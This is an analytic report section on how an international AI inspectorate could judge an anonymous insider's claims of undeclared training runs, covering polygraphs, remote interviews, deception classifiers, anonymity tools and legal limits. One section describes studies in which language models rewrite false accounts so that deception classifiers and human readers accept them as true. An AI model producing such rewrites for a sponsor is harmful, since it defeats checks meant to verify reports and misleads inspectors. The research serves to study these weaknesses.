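Audits cover more than the famous cases, but few examine how accurate polygraph tests are on informants. In 2006, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that four parts of the department, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), ran their own polygraph programmes and that seven more used the results.

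In 2019 the inspector general examined how the FBI judges its informants, whom it pays about $42 million a year. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the bureau had failed to validate sources properly, and that its reviews did not cover the full history of long-serving informants. Employees who did the reviews said that the bureau discouraged them from writing down their conclusions. This may matter more than any particular test, because if a reviewer doubts an informant but does not record it, the next agent may not know about those doubts, and nobody can later count how often reviewers were right.

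Agencies also ignore polygraph results. Since 2019, the DEA has imposed a three-year bar from certain jobs on applicants who fail its polygraph test. It nevertheless hired 66 special agents and 11 intelligence research specialists whose tests had indicated deception, according to Government Executive (2023). Some of these applicants may have been honest people who failed wrongly. But an agency that overrides results case by case loses the protection of a strict rule and treats the applicants it turns away unfairly. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Polygraphs* (2024) later examined whether the DEA judged results promptly, thoroughly and objectively, both in hiring and in vetting people abroad.

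The people who receive an insider's report can endanger her more than a mistaken test can. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested in 1994, sold the KGB the names of Russians secretly working for the United States, and at least ten of them later died. An unnamed official told the Miami Herald that Ames had passed two CIA polygraph tests while he was spying. The newspaper also reported that the examiners had done the tests incorrectly. An agency can explain almost any failure this way afterwards, and if it always does, no failure will count against the test.

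### Why these cases give no error rate

Cases like Nosenko, the Cubans, Source Two and Ames became public because something went wrong, so they are not good evidence that polygraph tests are usually wrong. When an honest defector passes, the agency keeps his name secret to protect him, and when a plant fails, the agency may not want his sponsor to find out.

The confession problem in field studies has the same structure. If a test's true error rate is E, and a mistake is k times as likely as a correct result to become public, then

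apparent error rate = kE / (kE + 1 − E)

If a test is wrong 20 percent of the time and its mistakes are 20 times as likely as its correct results to become public, 83 percent of the public cases will be mistakes. If the test is wrong only 5 percent of the time, about half of the public cases will still be mistakes.

Agencies that publish their own examples create the opposite bias. *The Accuracy and Utility of Polygraph Testing*, a government report, collects espionage cases in which examiners used the polygraph, but readers can't tell how many cases it omits. If correct results were 20 times as likely to be published as mistakes, a coin toss would seem to be right about 95 percent of the time. Nobody outside the agencies knows k, so outsiders can't calculate E from a count of famous cases.

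Some mistakes never become public or even known to the agency. If the CIA had sent Nosenko away in 1964, or never reopened his case, its files would record him as a false defector caught by the polygraph.

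## Evidence on remote, written and anonymous questioning

Like the analysts who relied on Curveball without meeting him, the inspectorate may never meet the engineer. It has her message and perhaps a way to reply.

A polygraph test requires an examiner and sensors attached to the source's body. Mailing the source an instrument wouldn't help, since Grubin and Vrij agreed in the CREST debate that accuracy depends on the design of the test and the skill of the examiner, and very little on the device. Inspectors can withhold what they know until the source has committed to an account, but this requires a live exchange. The verifiability approach, which counts the details someone could check, requires only a text.

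| Method | Video call | Typed messages back and forth | A single message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph test | Only if a helper attaches the sensors | No | No |
| Withheld evidence | Yes | Partly, because she has time to look things up or ask a sponsor | No |
| Counting checkable details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking the details | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody can ask her for more |

### Video, sound and text

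Two of the experiments on withheld evidence, by Li and colleagues and by Polman and colleagues, took place by video and had good results, but neither included an in-person comparison group.

Another experiment did compare face-to-face and video interviews. Its 243 participants played a trivia game with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and encouraged them to cheat. Professional interviewers then questioned them in one of the two settings. They judged participants' truthfulness somewhat more accurately face to face, but accuracy was low overall, ranging from 45 to 67 percent. The interviewers also rated liars as more dominant and more involved on video than face to face.

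The confessions in that experiment may matter more than the judgments. Interviewers got confessions from 79 percent of the people who had lied on their own initiative, but from only 58 percent of those whose lies the experimenter had approved. A planted source is more like the second group, because somebody has approved her lie too.

An inspector who can only hear the engineer loses little, and has no reason to insist if she refuses to turn on her camera. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* cites a meta-analysis in which people judged whether a speaker was lying. They were right 52 percent of the time when they could only see the speaker and 63 percent when they could only hear the speaker.

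Reading may make people more trusting. *Video killed the radio star* reports a test using real public pleas for the return of a missing relative, half of them made by the relative's killer. Observers were right 52.5 percent of the time, and no medium produced better overall accuracy than another. Those who read transcripts believed more of the speakers, and so recognised more of the honest ones. In the terms used earlier, reading changed their threshold but not their accuracy. Staff at an inspectorate that works mainly from written reports are likely to be more trusting too.

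*Applying the Asymmetric Information Management Technique to virtual interviewing* (2023) tested a method that should suit written messages. The interviewer explains that the more detail people give, the easier it will be to tell whether they are lying. Truth tellers then gave more detail than a control group, and liars gave less. The explanation raised the share of statements correctly classified from 59 to 72 percent, and it made no difference whether people spoke or wrote. That is encouraging for the inspectorate, which could put this explanation at the top of its reporting form. But the liars were volunteers who pretended to have done an activity similar to the real one, and none had a sponsor to write a long answer for them.

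The medium may matter more for the verifiability approach, since Palena and colleagues found that it changed how much liars and truth tellers differed in the share of checkable details they gave. An inspectorate therefore could not judge the engineer's message against a typical share from spoken interviews and would need figures for written reports.

Typed chat falls between a call and a letter. The inspector can ask follow-up questions and withhold evidence, but he can't tell whether the engineer is answering from memory, looking things up or typing what someone beside her dictates. A short time limit for answers would make outside help harder to use, but it would also hurt an honest engineer who types slowly in a foreign language or has to stop when a colleague walks in.

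### Delay and interpreters

The engineer may write months after what she saw, and days may pass between a question and her answer. In the experiment by Jupe and colleagues, people returned after a week, and only digital records distinguished truth tellers from liars. The interviewer asked one open question and told them it would be the only one, which is close to how a reporting form works.

People who received the stronger warning, which said that the interviewer might ask more about checkable details, gave fewer uncheckable details than anyone else and no more checkable ones than people who heard the standard warning. Jupe and colleagues suspect that honest people became cautious because they feared misremembering. An engineer who expects inspectors to check every detail might likewise leave out a date she is only fairly sure of. The form could ask her to include such details and mark how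 sure she is.

Delay might even help if the inspectors ask twice. In another experiment, interviewers used memory aids straight after an event. Truth tellers reported more than liars both then and later, and only the truth tellers' second accounts showed the gaps that real forgetting leaves. The engineer, however, can reread her first message before she writes the second. Her accounts would then match closely even if she were telling the truth, so an inspector would be wrong to take this as a sign of lying.

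Experiments in Vrij's laboratory have found that people give less detail when they speak through an interpreter. If the inspectors judged the amount of detail in the engineer's account by a standard set by people speaking their own language, she would seem more deceptive than she is. Writing in her own language avoids this problem while she gives her account, and a translator can work on the text afterwards.

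### Voices, eyes and faces

Companies sell voice stress analysis software for telephone calls and recordings. The software looks for small changes in the voice that stress supposedly causes. It has the same weakness as the polygraph, because a frightened honest person is also under stress.

The best-known field test took place in an Oklahoma jail in 2006. Researchers asked more than 300 people who had just been arrested about recent drug use and ran their answers through two commercial programs. They checked the answers against urine tests, which are more reliable evidence of lying than confessions are. The programs flagged 15 percent of the people who had lied about drugs and 8.5 percent of those who had told the truth, so if half the people tested were lying, the programs would be right about 53 percent of the time. Taken at face value, these rates mean that a flag would raise a 30 percent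 chance that the engineer is lying to 43 percent, and no flag would lower it only to 28 percent.

Fewer of the arrestees lied than in an earlier survey at the same jail, done without such software. People may be more honest when tested with a lie detector they believe in, much as Grubin argues for the polygraph. But a sponsor who has read about the Oklahoma test can tell a planted source that she has nothing to fear from the software.

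Eye-tracking tests measure changes in a person's pupils and reading as they respond to true-or-false statements on a screen. Converus, which employs the polygraph researcher Mark Handler, sells one. Researchers who developed the method produced much of the published evidence for it. The test requires no examiner or name, but it needs a suitable camera, steady light and some assurance that the right person is taking it, so in practice the engineer would have to go to a supervised place. Like the polygraph, it is best suited to questions about her own conduct.

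The European Union funded a more ambitious system, iBorderCtrl, between 2016 and 2019. An animated border guard questioned travellers through their webcams, and software scored their facial movements for signs of lying. The system was about 75 percent accurate in an early test with 32 volunteers, but with so few people, the true figure could easily have been below 60 percent or close to 90. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried it at a Hungarian border crossing and answered all 16 questions truthfully. The system marked four of her answers as false, though one traveller's result is weak evidence of the error rate. The engineer would have far more at stake in a webcam interview, and she would be giving a recording of her face to an organisation she has tried to keep from learning her name.

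### Programs that classify statements

Software that analyses only the text requires the least from the person being assessed. Researchers train a classifier on statements already labelled true or false, then use it to label new ones. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 3,653 such classifiers from 25 years of research. On an even mix of true and false statements, they were right 74.4 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4).

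This is better than the 68 percent that Hartwig and Bond estimated for formulas built on ordinary behaviour. But newer technology has added little. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical methods, probably because researchers mostly just asked them for a verdict. Smaller language models, which researchers usually trained further on the task, did 3.5 points better than the simple methods.

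The average is weak evidence about insiders. Of the 289 reports, 42 percent were about fake reviews, and only 12 percent used statements whose truth could be fully verified. The most reused dataset combines genuine TripAdvisor reviews with fakes by paid writers, so a program may do well on it by learning to tell the two sources apart. In offline experiments, such as laboratory studies, the estimated accuracy was only 62 percent, with an interval from 45 to 76 percent.

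Programs lose further accuracy when applied to new material. Loconte and colleagues put the average loss at 4.7 points and cite studies in which a program trained on one kind of lie did no better than chance on another. Nobody has a large collection of true and false reports about training runs, so the inspectorate would have to use a program trained on something else. Signs of lying also carried over poorly from one language to another, and 82 percent of the reports used only English.

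The same calculation can be applied to a classifier's verdict, again assuming that 30 percent of reports are lies and that 16 percent of honest people fail. It treats each accuracy figure as meaning equal error rates for liars and truth tellers, such as 38 percent each in the second row. Reducing the error rate for honest people to 16 percent then lets more liars pass.

| Accuracy on an even mix, equal errors | Liars who fail when 16% of honest people do | Chance of a lie after a fail | After a pass |
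|---|---|---|---|
| 74% (all programs) | 62% | 63% | 16% |
| 62% (offline experiments) | 35% | 48% | 25% |

The result in the first row is close to the polygraph's in the laboratory. The result in the second row, which is the safer guide, is close to that of scoring checkable details by hand. Loconte and colleagues also found that the programs performed poorly when nine in ten statements were of one kind. The programs averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on this material, while always guessing the more common kind would have given 90 percent.

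The most dangerous report may be one that contains a single lie, such as the recruited employee's, which describes Hall 2 truthfully but falsely calls the job undeclared. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested programs on largely true accounts with lies embedded in them. The best program reached 64 percent accuracy. An existing program trained on other lies reached 56 percent and recognised only 35 percent of the deceptive statements. An inspectorate that borrowed a classifier could expect similar results.

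Loconte and colleagues nevertheless regard classifiers as the best available way to judge statements, because they beat unaided people and can process large numbers of texts. They also suggest a more modest use, in which the software marks features such as details or named people and a person makes the judgment. That seems the better use for the inspectorate. A program could list the checkable details in the engineer's message within seconds, and an inspector could see at once whether it had missed one.

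### False accounts written with AI help

A sponsor can now use a language model instead of a talented writer to make a false written account look true. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) took 243 true and 262 invented stories about events in people's lives and had a language model rewrite the invented ones to look true. When readers rated the original stories for detail, the true ones scored higher, with an effect size of 0.30. After a rewrite aimed at such readers, the difference vanished (−0.04). A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 64 percent to 51 percent when the rewrite was aimed at it.

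Rewrites aimed at the wrong judge mostly failed. Readers still told the stories apart (effect size 0.36) when the language model's rewrites were meant to fool the classifier, and the classifier was still right 63 percent of the time when they were meant to fool readers. A sponsor therefore gains most by knowing how the inspectorate will judge a report. This weakens the case for publishing the method, which had looked like a strength of the verifiability approach, at least where inspectors only score a text and don't check it.

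Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had a language model and people rewrite lies that a classifier had identified with high confidence, to see whether the new versions would pass as truthful. Each had up to ten attempts at a statement and saw the classifier's verdict after every one. In the end, the classifier classified as truthful 90.6 percent of the lies that the model rewrote and 52.7 percent of those that people rewrote.

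Suppose the classifier accepts 78 percent of honest statements that nobody has rewritten, in line with its overall accuracy before the attacks. A rewritten lie would then be slightly more likely to pass than an untouched true report, so a pass would raise the chance that the engineer is lying from 30 to 33 percent. A sponsor would have a harder time than the model did, because an inspectorate wouldn't show senders its verdicts, but the sponsor could practise on a similar program of its own.

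The stories in both studies were personal memories, such as a holiday or a friend who came to stay. A false report about a data centre would also need technical facts, such as the correct date of a power cut, which a rewrite can't supply. The results therefore cast much more doubt on methods that judge how an account reads than on methods that check whether it is true.

Honest sources use language models too. The engineer may have one translate her message, or rewrite it so that her employer can't recognise her style. Her report would read like a planted one that had been through the same program. An inspector who treated signs of AI writing as evidence of lying would punish her for a sensible precaution. He could ask her to attach rough notes in her own words, but these would bring back the risk of her employer recognising her style.

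### The details that give her away

Details that help inspectors check an anonymous insider's report may also help her employer identify her. For example, she might write that she badged into Hall 2 on 3 March with Priya Nair, who showed her the wall screen. The example uses invented numbers for a developer with 4,000 employees.

| What the developer learns about the source | Employees who fit |
|---|---|
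| She works for the company | 4,000 |
| She works at the site | 300 |
| She was in Hall 2 on 3 March | 40 |
| Priya Nair showed her the screen | 1 |

The message that names nobody contains nothing to check and could have come from any of the 300 people at the site. The seven checkable details in the other message narrow the possible senders to one person. The developer could identify that person without seeing the message, through a leak from the inspectorate or a careless question to a manager.

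A detail helps to show that the engineer is an insider if few outsiders know it, but it endangers her if few insiders know it. The inspectors should therefore ask for things that hundreds of employees know and no outsider would, such as which entrance closed for repairs in May. A correct answer shows only that she, or someone who briefed her, knows the site. The strongest evidence of an undeclared run would be the location of the saved copies of the model, which perhaps five people know. She has to decide whether to risk revealing it, and the inspectors should tell her beforehand how few people are likely to know it.

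Checking the engineer's report can expose her even if the inspectors keep it secret, because the developer will suspect a tip if they visit a site they would otherwise rarely visit. Frequent routine visits would protect her better than any promise of secrecy. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that someone has reported the site, and the inspectors always follow up a report. If they otherwise visit 2 percent of sites a year at random, their arrival raises the developer's estimate from 5 to 72 percent. If they otherwise visit half of all sites at random, the estimate rises only to about 10 percent.

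The inspectors can hide a request for records in the same way, by asking several developers for six months of door logs from every hall. This makes more work for the companies and gives the inspectorate far more personal data than it needs. It is also slow, and a developer with something to hide could use the time to delete the evidence.

### Asking questions without knowing her name

An inspectorate can recover some of what it loses when a source is anonymous, most simply by using a channel that carries messages both ways. News organisations use software called SecureDrop, which a source reaches through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. When she sends her first message, SecureDrop gives her a random code phrase, which she uses to return and read replies.

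Suppose the engineer has sent the vaguer passage, about a screen she saw through a glass door. The inspector can ask how she knew it showed a training run, and she might answer that the job's name contained the word "pretrain". That gives the inspectors something to look for, and it might reveal that she mistook a test for a training run. He can then ask what else happened at the site that spring, without mentioning that he has the electricity company's figures, and see whether she reports the power cut in April.

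The withheld-evidence interview works less well through such a channel. The engineer may take two days to answer, which gives a sponsor time to find out about the power cut. Anyone who has the code phrase can reply, so several people could write as one engineer. Anonymous messages are also easy to send. A rival could submit ten reports under ten names, and the inspectors might mistake them for reports from ten witnesses.

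A trusted intermediary, such as a lawyer or an ombudsman, could deal with part of this. The engineer could show him her passport and employment contract, and he would tell the inspectorate only that she has worked at the site since 2023 and has access to its halls. He could also put the inspectors' questions to her in person and withhold their evidence until she had answered. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 reports were lies. If half of the lies came from people who had never worked for the developer, and he screened out all of those, the share of lies would fall from 30 to about 18 percent.

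That figure assumes every honest source would agree to meet the intermediary. If a third refused, 24 percent of the remaining reports would be lies, and the inspectorate would lose 233 honest reports unless it also accepted reports without an intermediary. It should accept them and treat a refusal to meet him as weak evidence of lying at most, because a frightened employee has good reason to tell nobody her name.

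The intermediary is also a risk. Ames betrayed sources whose names he knew, and an intermediary could be bribed, hacked or forced by a court to talk. Curveball's reports show how an account can change when other people pass it on. The intermediary should therefore send her exact words with only the identifying parts removed, mark each removal, and keep no copy of her passport. If the inspectors give him evidence to withhold, they also have to trust him with what they know about the site.

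The last remedy allows her to prove where she works without revealing who she is. Cryptographers proposed ring signatures in 2001 for much the same purpose. Each employee keeps a private key secret and has a matching public key that anyone may see. An ordinary digital signature shows whose private key produced it. For a ring signature, the engineer combines her private key with the public keys of, say, 499 colleagues, who needn't agree or even know. Anyone can then verify that one of the 500 signed the message, but not tell which one.

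She needs a list of her colleagues' public keys, and the inspectors need some reason to believe the list is genuine. Some engineers publish keys on code-sharing sites, but they may be a small share of the staff. States and developers could instead agree that every employee will register a key. But a developer that ran the register could add invented employees and use their keys to send false reports, for example so that inspectors grow tired of tips about its sites, so an outside body would have to check the register against payroll or tax records.

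A larger ring hides the engineer better but proves less about her. If it holds the keys of all 4,000 company employees, her signature shows only that she works there. If it holds only the keys of the 40 people who were in Hall 2, her signature shows that she was there, but she is far easier to find. Neither signature shows that her story is true, because a sponsor can recruit an employee or buy her key.

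Some ring signatures are linkable, meaning anyone can see when the same key has signed twice, without learning whose key it is. If a second message about Hall 2 were signed with a different key, the inspectors would know that two registered employees had reported the same site, unless one person controlled both keys. They could then ask each sender separately about something neither message had mentioned.

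## Which methods an international AI inspectorate could lawfully and fairly use

The inspectorate can't use a method that its founding agreement or the law where the engineer lives forbids, however accurate the method is. No states have signed such an agreement, but several groups of researchers have described what one might contain.

### What researchers have proposed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways for states to check one another's AI work. Three rely on chips, network equipment or sensors, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

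One argument for relying on people is that large AI projects involve hundreds of them, and so many people find it hard to keep a secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta named 529 for Llama 3. Suppose 300 people work at a site and inspectors interview 30 of them at random. If 30 of the 300 know about a hidden run, the inspectors have a 96 percent chance of interviewing at least one of them. If only six know, the chance is 47 percent. A developer that chooses the interviewees can reduce that chance to zero, and someone who knows may still lie. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of interviews unclear for much the same reasons.

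They would limit interviews to a narrow list of subjects agreed by both sides, so employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets. They also suggest that developers regularly send staff to a building that the inspectorate controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long she stayed. Inside, an employee could read the developer's declarations on a screen hidden from both sides' representatives and say whether they matched what she knew.

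This would help with honest mistakes. If the engineer found the run she saw in Hall 2 on the list of declared runs, she would know she had nothing to report. It would also make it harder for a planted source to claim she had mistaken a declared run for a secret one.

Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only after an allegation has been independently confirmed, because money might tempt employees to invent one. They say better lie detection than now exists would make interviews more robust, but they don't recommend developing it because it could be abused.

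In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect less from insiders. They think whistleblowing could work in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armies or secret government projects. A state could employ only loyal people, threaten their families, or keep anyone who had seen a violation away from the inspectors. In their appendix on interviews, they do not suggest lie detection, but they point out that a legal duty to tell the inspectors the truth is not enough reason to believe people will.

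Interviews also reveal things the inspectors have no right to know, so a state might refuse to allow them. Harack and colleagues describe an extreme remedy in which each employee visits a neutral building and gives a single yes-or-no answer, and both sides see only the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 employees answer whether they know of a violation, and that 1 percent of those who know of none say yes by mistake or out of spite. If there is no violation, about five people will say yes. If five employees know of a real violation and three of them say yes, the total rises to about eight, but a total of eight or more would occur about 13 percent of the time with no violation. The method protects employees very well, but the inspectors couldn't question any of them individually.

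The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has made the most detailed suggestions. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have inspectors interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees of their safety, and offer whistleblowers asylum. The paper estimates that states could set up both within a year. MIRI's *Summary* of that work calls whistleblower programmes useful, mentions interviews only in a footnote, and leaves out lie detection.

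One MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), suggests funding research into lie detection and using it to screen researchers and officials who might know about a secret project. The paper lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain research, roughly in order of promise. Of the eight that target secret projects, whistleblowers rank first, interviews fourth and polygraphs seventh. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

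Screening AI researchers would raise the same problem as screening laboratory staff for spies, because many honest people would fail. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. If 20,000 honest researchers took a test that wrongly fails 16 percent of honest people, 3,200 would fail and need investigating. A test this inaccurate is more useful when inspectors already have a specific report to investigate.

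The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is the most cautious of these documents. The board, whose advice does not represent the UN's position, lists whistleblower protections as one of four ways to check developers, along with audits, software records and hardware. It doesn't mention interviews or lie detection. It describes these protections as a way for employees to credibly confirm their employers' claims, which is nearly the opposite of what the engineer wants to do.

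### No inspectorate yet

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither mentions inspections. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The accord in the title protects supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic pressure, and does not set up an inspectorate.

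The two presidents met again later in November and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement, and that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Because the agreement is unwritten, inspectors have no terms to check and no right to question anyone under it.

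Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time. They see a more immediate problem in the lack of any US federal law specifically requiring AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. An inspectorate would therefore start with few official records to check an insider's account against. A treaty could supply some. Under MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors could continuously measure power use and network traffic at declared sites. But the draft lets states give inspectors less access to sensitive facilities, and MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

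### What existing inspectors may ask

Chemical weapons inspectors have the clearest written right to interview people. The Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview the staff of a site they inspect, but only with representatives of the inspected state in the room. The state may object to a question it considers irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the team submits the question in writing and the state must reply. The inspectors can't force anyone to talk, but they may record a refusal in their report.

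This protects the accused state but does little for the engineer, because an official would hear every answer she gave if the inspectors interviewed her at the site. The convention also has rules for investigating alleged attacks, under which inspectors may interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. A person accusing a government is safer being interviewed outside that government's country. When investigators from the organisation that runs the inspections looked into an alleged attack on the Syrian town of Douma, they interviewed some witnesses in another country, named only as "Country X" in their 2019 report.

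Nuclear inspectors have weaker rights to interview people than their reputation suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors talk to plant operators as part of their work. But neither its standard safeguards agreement nor the Additional Protocol, which widened its access in the 1990s, gives inspectors a general right to question individuals in private. In 2005 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran for access to individuals as a measure beyond Iran's formal obligations. Harack and colleagues say the agency can interview declared nuclear staff, but they cite a guide for national safety regulators, which doesn't establish the agency's own powers.

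The strongest interview powers came from UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002. It required Iraq to give inspectors private access to any official or other person they wished to interview. The inspectors could choose the place, exclude Iraqi observers, and take interviewees and their families abroad.

| | Whom inspectors may interview | Who else may be present |
|---|---|---|
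| Chemical weapons inspections | Staff of the site | Representatives of the inspected state |
| Nuclear safeguards | Operators in the course of inspections; others if the state agrees | Depends on the state |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Any official or other person | Nobody from the government, if the inspectors so choose |

Few Iraqis agreed to private interviews with UN inspectors. Hans Blix, who led them, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. He doubted that interviews inside Iraq could be free of undue influence and planned to request interviews abroad, but the inspectors left the country later that month, before the invasion.

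A scientist's refusal to talk privately is hard to interpret, because even one with nothing to hide may fear what his own government will do to him afterwards. Denials are also hard to interpret. Iraq turned out to have no biological weapons, so a scientist who denied working on them in 2003 may well have been honest. But a government convinced that the weapons existed could attribute his denial to coaching, as Nosenko's handlers did with evidence in his favour.

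The Security Council could impose these terms on Iraq, which had lost a war. The United States and China can veto any resolution, so an AI inspectorate will get only the interview powers that both accept. The two countries might agree to different rules for different people. An official or site manager who speaks for the developer could be interviewed under the chemical weapons rules, since he has no reason to hide his answers from the developer. An insider who accuses the developer should be able to talk in private, and outside the country if she can leave.

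### The law where the engineer lives

Under the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not require or even suggest that an employee take a lie detector test, and may not punish anyone who refuses. The Act also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices. The inspectorate does not employ the engineer, so the Act would probably not stop it from testing her. But a developer that urged its staff to take the inspectorate's tests, or used the results, would probably break the law. So American negotiators could not promise to have company staff tested unless Congress changed the Act.

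The Act does not apply to government employers, and federal agencies may test some contractors' staff who work on national security. A private employer may also ask an employee to take a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect them. A developer might claim that the engineer's copying of records was theft or industrial espionage. She could refuse the test, and the developer would need other evidence before it could discipline her.

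Sending the report may be illegal. American law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer, or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't list international inspectorates. This strengthens the case for using a lawyer as an intermediary, although the lawyer would still need legal protection to pass the secrets on. Chinese law makes it a crime to give state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation. An agreement that asks insiders to come forward would have to oblige every member state to exempt them from such laws, and the engineer would still have to trust her government to honour the exemption.

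Courts treat polygraph results in very different ways, as these examples show.

| Place | Treatment of polygraph tests |
|---|---|
| Germany | In 1998 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a voluntary test does not violate human dignity, but that the results are completely unsuitable as evidence |
| Japan | In 1968 the Supreme Court accepted results as evidence in a case where the defence had consented |
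| India | In 2010 the Supreme Court banned compulsory tests; voluntary results are not evidence, but facts that investigators discover through them may be |
| Belgium | Since 2020 a statute has let police offer voluntary tests, whose results can only support other evidence |
| England and Wales | The authorities can require some offenders on release to take tests, but prosecutors can't use the results against them in a criminal trial |
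| New Mexico, United States | A judge may admit results that meet the state's conditions |

The Indian rule would suit an inspectorate best, because it gives weight to what investigators find rather than to the polygraph chart. If an admission during the test leads inspectors to a sponsor, they can present the evidence they find to any government without mentioning the test.

European judges have also considered whether a person in a weak position can freely agree to a test. In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a Nigerian man who had sought asylum in Hungary because he was gay. The authorities had rejected his account after a psychologist gave him personality tests, including one in which he drew a person in the rain. The court held that authorities may not use such tests to establish an asylum seeker's sexual orientation. It added that his consent was not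 necessarily free, since his circumstances put him under pressure to agree.

The ruling concerned sexual orientation, a far more intimate matter than a training run, so it would not automatically prevent a polygraph test of the engineer. But if she hopes for asylum, she is under much the same pressure to consent. To rely on her consent, an inspectorate would have to ensure that a separate body decided on her asylum and never learned whether she had taken a test.

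### Software that judges honesty

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that police, border or asylum authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk but does not forbid them. Their makers must test and document their accuracy and design them so that a person can oversee and override them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't cover a conventional polygraph, whose charts a human examiner scores by hand, because it is not an AI system.

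An inspectorate may also fall outside these rules, because it is not a police force and because the Act, under some conditions, exempts international organisations that cooperate with the EU on law enforcement. That would be a poor reason to question a frightened engineer with a tool that European police could use only under strict conditions. The inspectorate could promise in its own rules to meet the EU's standard.

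Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A developer that ran such software during internal interviews to find out who had written to the inspectorate would risk breaking this ban.

### Questioning without pressure

The most widely cited international standard for interviews is the *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021), known as the Méndez Principles after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on torture who led the group that wrote them. They are not binding, but they set out how police, intelligence officers and other officials should interview suspects, witnesses and victims. Interviewers should seek accurate information instead of a confession, build rapport, keep an open mind, and respect legal safeguards such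 as access to a lawyer and an interpreter. They should also make allowance for vulnerable people, which would reasonably include an engineer who might lose her job, her freedom or her right to live in a country.

Experimental evidence supports this approach. Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014), in *Accusatorial and information-gathering interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, reviewed two ways of questioning suspects. In an accusatorial interrogation, the interrogator asserts that the suspect is guilty, cuts off denials and offers excuses that make confessing easier. In an information-gathering interview, the interviewer asks open questions and lets the suspect explain any contradictions.

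In five field studies, the accusatorial and information-gathering methods both produced more confessions than direct questioning. Police records couldn't show how many of the confessions were true, so Meissner and colleagues also reviewed 12 laboratory experiments in which the researchers knew who was guilty. In these experiments, the accusatorial method produced more true confessions and more false ones. The information-gathering method kept the rate of true confessions at least as high and reduced the false ones. The reviewers warn that they had few studies.

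The volunteers in the experiments were questioned about their own acts. The engineer's equivalent of a false confession would be to withdraw a true report, saying that she had made it up or exaggerated, so that the questioning would stop. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the pressure is the same. The inspectorate would also be less likely to discover the error, because a withdrawn report ends the inquiry, while a false confession to a crime may still be found not to fit the evidence. The CIA's plan to fabricate a confession for Nosenko is the extreme case of what the Méndez Principles are meant to prevent.

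An inspector can withhold evidence in this kind of interview as long as he does not lie. He can ask the engineer about her spring without mentioning the hotel record from Lisbon, but he can't claim to have a witness who doesn't exist. Approaches that lead people to overestimate what the interviewer knows come closer to lying, even when everything he says is true. An inspectorate could set a limit by requiring inspectors to list their evidence beforehand and having a colleague compare the recording with the list.

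### Five tests of legitimacy

An inspectorate could ask five questions about any method. Is it valid for people who make claims about others? Is it free of coercion and deception? Is it lawful where the person lives? Does it protect the person's identity? Can the accused state contest the result? The table applies these questions to the engineer's case.

| Method | Valid? | Free of coercion and deception? | Lawful? | Safe for her identity? | Open to challenge? |
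|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison question test | Untested on accusers | Rarely | Varies by country | No | Barely |
| Concealed information test | Only for hidden ties to a sponsor | Yes, if voluntary | Varies by country | No | In part |
| Voice or face software | No | Only if she knows about it | Restricted in the EU | No | Barely |
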